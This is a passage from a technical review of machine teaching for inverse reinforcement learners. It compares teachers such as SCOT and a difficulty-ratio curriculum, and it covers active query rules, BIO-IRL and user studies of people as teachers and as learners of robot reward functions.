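Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers in a driving simulator with five lanes of each of eight types. The reward was linear in eight features, such as stones, grass, cars and pedestrians, and the learner already knew how to drive in four of the lane types. Over ten runs, the omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest. The blackbox teacher was slower, but much faster than a teacher that chose demonstrations at random.

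A second test revealed a weakness in choosing demonstrations by loss. It added a lane reserved for vehicles with several occupants, where driving earned a reward of 1, or a penalty of 5 if police were present. A learner with a linear reward function could not represent this rule, so the gap on that lane stayed large. The blackbox teacher therefore kept choosing that lane, and the learner ended up worse overall than one with a random teacher. The problem disappeared when the learner's reward function included a squared term, which let features interact.

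### An adaptive curriculum against SCOT's fixed batch

*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* proposes a rule that needs only the two policies. It scores a trajectory by

∏ π_T(a|s) / π_L(a|s),

where π_T and π_L are the probabilities that the teacher and the learner would take each action along the way. The paper calls this a ratio of difficulty scores, because it treats a demonstration as difficult for an agent that would be unlikely to produce it. The teacher picks the trajectory with the highest ratio, which is natural for the teacher and surprising to the learner.

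The rule works because of a simple identity. In an environment without randomness and with a linear reward, the paper takes the probability that an agent with weights w produces trajectory ξ to be proportional to e^(w·Φ(ξ)). If w* is the target weight vector, the logarithm of the ratio is then

(w* − w)·Φ(ξ) + a constant.

Apart from another constant, this is also how far the learner's next step goes in the direction of w*. The teacher can therefore find the demonstration that moves the learner furthest in that direction without knowing the learner's weights or update rule. This selection rule ignores overshooting, so the theorem that supports it assumes small steps. The paper also proves that the number of demonstrations grows with log(1/ε), again provided that the available demonstrations are rich enough.

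Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, was one of the baselines in the paper's driving test, which had eight types of task and five tasks of each type. The learner initially knew either one or four of the types, and the results are averages over ten runs. SCOT computed its whole batch before teaching began, and its teacher gave random demonstrations after the learner had seen the batch. The ratio rule consistently beat both SCOT and a purely random teacher, and did about as well as the blackbox teacher, which needs the true reward.

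The test cannot show how much of SCOT's deficit came from its fixed batch and how much from the reward, because every run used a non-linear reward that included the reserved lane with its police penalty. The half-space constraints that SCOT covers assume a linear reward.

Other results suggest that both causes matter. SCOT aims for the smallest possible batch, and this learner takes only one step per lesson, so much of the SCOT teacher's course probably consisted of random demonstrations. Random teaching was also much slower than adaptive teaching in Kamalaruban and colleagues' linear test, so SCOT would probably have trailed even with a linear reward. But adapting to the learner was not enough by itself, since the omniscient teacher adapts at every step and still did poorly with the learner that already knew four task types. The paper attributes this to the non-linear reward, which makes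 steering towards one fixed set of weights less reliable. A fairer test of SCOT would use a linear reward and repeat the batch until the learner had absorbed it.

With the ratio rule, the learner did about as well when the teacher checked its policy only once every 40 steps as when the teacher checked every time. The rule also works for a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward, which has no consistent region for SCOT or volume reduction to shrink.

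Other work from the same period as these experiments (2019 to 2021) looked at teachers who know less about the learner. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) covers cases where the teacher does not know how the learner updates, or where no helpful teacher is available. In simulations and with a real robot, its curriculum for teachers trained the learner faster than random demonstrations did. Its method for a learner that sets its own pace was faster than learning from the whole batch at once. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* continued this line of work in 2023.

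### Several learners at once

A teacher may also have to teach a group whose members interpret the same demonstration differently. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, proposed the first algorithm for teaching such a group. They found that as the learners differ more, a single demonstration may not work for everyone.

Suppose the true weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −2), and two learners have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. From the top-right cell, the first learner should cut through grey (a return of −3.61 against −4.10), while the second should go around (−1.94 against −2.25). If the teacher goes around, the first learner infers that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white. If the teacher cuts through, the second infers that grey is at most 1.375 times as bad. Both inferences exclude the true weights, so the teacher has to give each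 learner a separate demonstration from that cell. If the true weights were (−1, −4), both learners should go around, and one demonstration would serve them both.

In a 2021 paper on multiple learners, Lopes and Melo present an algorithm that uses set-cover selection to choose one or more demonstrations that leave every learner with a reward compatible with the task.

### Learners that choose their own queries

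An active learner doesn't know the true reward, so it cannot run SCOT, but a researcher who does know the reward can use SCOT's sequence as a yardstick, as Brown and Niekum did on their 10×10 grids. After each query there, the learner saw an optimal trajectory of 20 steps. The three query rules were:

- Max Entropy asks about the state where the learner is least certain which action is best.
- Max Infogain asks for the trajectory that the learner expects to change its beliefs about the reward the most.
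- Max VaR asks about the state where the learner's preferred action has the highest value at risk, meaning the 95th percentile of the policy loss over the rewards it still considers plausible.

Max Infogain resembles volume reduction, except that the learner has to average over what the teacher might do. It did better than Max Entropy on later queries, but only Max VaR came close to SCOT.

A learner can be most uncertain about what to do in one state but risk a larger loss in another. Suppose it has a 50% chance of losing 0.1 in one state and a 10% chance of losing 20 in a second. Max Entropy queries the first state, where the learner is less certain. Max VaR queries the second, because the 95th percentile of the loss is 20 there and only 0.1 in the first. But if the chance of losing 20 were 4%, the 95th percentile in the second state would be zero and Max VaR would query the first, even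 though the average loss in the second would be 16 times as high.

Brown and Niekum present SCOT's sequence of demonstrations as an approximate lower bound on the number of queries an active learner needs. An active learner could need fewer, because greedy set cover can use more demonstrations than necessary and a learner may behave well before it has seen every constraint. SCOT also orders its demonstrations by how many constraints they cover, so a rule based on loss could do better over the first few queries.

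They also designed a learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), that treats the teacher's choice of demonstration as evidence. Suppose a learner in the six-cell grid sees only the bottom-middle demonstration. If the true weights were (−1, −4), a teacher trying to be informative would have started in the top-right cell, so the learner has reason to doubt those weights. For each candidate reward, BIO-IRL runs SCOT as if that reward were true. It measures how closely the constraints from the actual demonstrations match the BEC's in angle, and does the same for an equal number of SCOT's demonstrations. It then multiplies the usual likelihood by e^(−λ·gap), where the gap is the difference between the two measurements and λ expresses confidence that the teacher chooses well. In a simulated task of moving balls into four bins, with 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL learned more efficiently than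 ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. However, SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, so BIO-IRL's assumption about the teacher was exactly right.

### People as teachers

Few people choose demonstrations that well without help. Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people online to teach one of their four navigation tasks, with ten people in each of eight groups. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also advised, based on patterns in volume reduction's choices, to show every type of terrain and to start where several routes were good options, because a path teaches little if its alternatives are obviously bad.

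Participants chose only the start of each demonstration. When they clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from it, so nobody could demonstrate a mistake. To encourage good teaching, the researchers offered a $4 prize to whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples.

Five of 40 participants chose an optimal set of demonstrations without guidance, compared with 17 of 40 with guidance. The table also gives the average share of the cube of possible weights that remained consistent with the demonstrations.

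| Task | Optimal teachers, no guidance | Optimal teachers, guidance | Share left, no guidance | Share left, guidance | Share left by the algorithm | p-value for the change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | below 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | 0.06 |

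The paper's text reports a statistically significant improvement only for Task 3, but its table gives a p-value below 0.05 only for Task 2. The table is probably right, since its test statistic is larger for Task 2 (2.59) than for Task 3 (1.96), and 2.59 does correspond to a p-value below 0.05. There is evidence of an overall benefit either way, because with the four tasks combined, the number of optimal teachers rose from 5 to 17 out of 40, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

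Even with guidance, most people's demonstrations left far more uncertainty than the algorithm's. Some people assumed the longest path was the most informative, some started too close to the goal, and some gave too few demonstrations. In Task 2, three people who missed the best start still chose paths through the important junction between the long light route and the short dark one. The study scored people by the volume of rewards still possible after their demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much better a learner would have behaved.

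These results suggest that learners such as BIO-IRL could draw false conclusions from what human teachers leave out. A learner that assumed its teacher had chosen the best possible demonstrations would have been wrong about 35 of the 40 people who taught without guidance and 23 of the 40 who had it.

### People as learners

The learner can also be a person, such as a co-worker whom a delivery robot shows when it will drive through mud. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts with SCOT's demonstrations and adds easier ones before them. To find these, it measures how large a region of possible rewards each candidate demonstration leaves, and treats a demonstration that leaves a smaller region as more informative but harder. It sorts the candidates into six groups by region size and takes demonstrations from every other group, ordered from easy to hard. Within a group,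 it favors scenes that resemble the previous one and have little clutter, so that the viewer can see which change in the scene altered the robot's route.

The same measure can predict how hard a test question will be. The fewer rewards that lead to the same route, the more precisely a person needs to know the robot's priorities to predict that route.

The paper reports two online studies in which a total of 162 participants watched demonstrations in three small grid worlds and then predicted the agent's best route in new ones. The measure of difficulty predicted their performance well. They found the best route in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

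The measure was much less useful for choosing what to show. In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per world, with low, medium or maximum information. People who saw the maximum-information set, which SCOT chose, got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for the medium set and 67% for the low one. These differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction from the half-space model's prediction. People also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative.

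The second study gave 108 people five demonstrations per world, always ending with SCOT's. Ordering them from easy to hard worked no better than ordering them from hard to easy. On hard tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did best, with 46% correct compared with 34% for the easy-to-hard order. The researchers suggest that some people may have copied routes, since highly informative demonstrations resemble the hard tests. Making the scenes simpler and more alike had a clearer benefit, but only on hard tests, where people answered 45% correctly with the best visual choices and 31% with the worst. It had no effect on easy and medium tests.

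One reason for SCOT's poor results may be that people don't compare the robot's route with the same alternatives as the half-space constraints do. The constraints change a single action and then return to the robot's policy, whereas a person may imagine an entirely different route. A 2022 follow-up by the same three researchers addressed this by choosing demonstrations that differ from what the person probably expects. People did better on later ideas in the course but worse on earlier ones, perhaps because the course moved on before they had understood the early ones.

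*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore adds tests during the lessons. Its program represents a person's beliefs as a set of candidate weight vectors. Each demonstration gives half-space constraints, as it does for SCOT, but a vector on the wrong side of a boundary stays in the set, and its influence falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary. The program can then correct its estimate if it wrongly treated a demonstration as understood. It also uses wrong answers to update the estimate, by comparing the person's route with the correct one.

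The program teaches a few related constraints at a time and then tests them. After a wrong answer, it shows the correct route, demonstrates the missed constraint again in a new example, and keeps testing until the person gets it right. Lee and colleagues compared this full loop with two simpler versions, one that gave only demonstrations and one that added tests and corrections but no further help. They recruited 206 people and analysed 68 in each group. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group, so the full loop did not simply give people more material.

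| Version | Average regret, both tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.24 |

Regret here is the reward lost in the final test by predicting the wrong route. It was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone, mostly because of the harder of the two tasks, where regret was 0.33 instead of 0.62. The middle version did not differ significantly from either of the others, but its average regret was much closer to the full loop's, which suggests that simple tests and corrections may provide much of the benefit. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between versions.

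All three groups saw demonstrations that the program selected using constraints. The experiment therefore shows that responding to mistakes helps, but it does not show that selecting demonstrations this way is better for people than using a simpler method.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried a different kind of practice question with nearly the same course. One group predicted the robot's route, as before. A second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake, and then corrected it. The wrong routes came from the most common errors in earlier data, so that they would reflect real misunderstandings. All participants took a test straight after the lessons and another 24 to 36 hours later.

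The type of question had no significant effect on either test, or on the change between them. The group that only made predictions got slightly worse over the delay, while the other two improved. Narayan interprets this as a sign that those two groups retained more, but the evidence is weak. Only 39 people took part, and 30 returned for the second test, including 8 of the 13 who had explained their predictions. Differences between the people who returned and those who didn't could account for a trend of this size.

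The written explanations give better evidence about how people learn from demonstrations. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs of different features and the trade-offs between them, which resembles inverse reinforcement learning. Only two mostly tried to copy earlier examples. People who reasoned about costs generally predicted the robot's routes best, although they may have been able to explain the trade-offs because they already understood the task. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that many people infer a reward, even if they don't extract every constraint from a single viewing.
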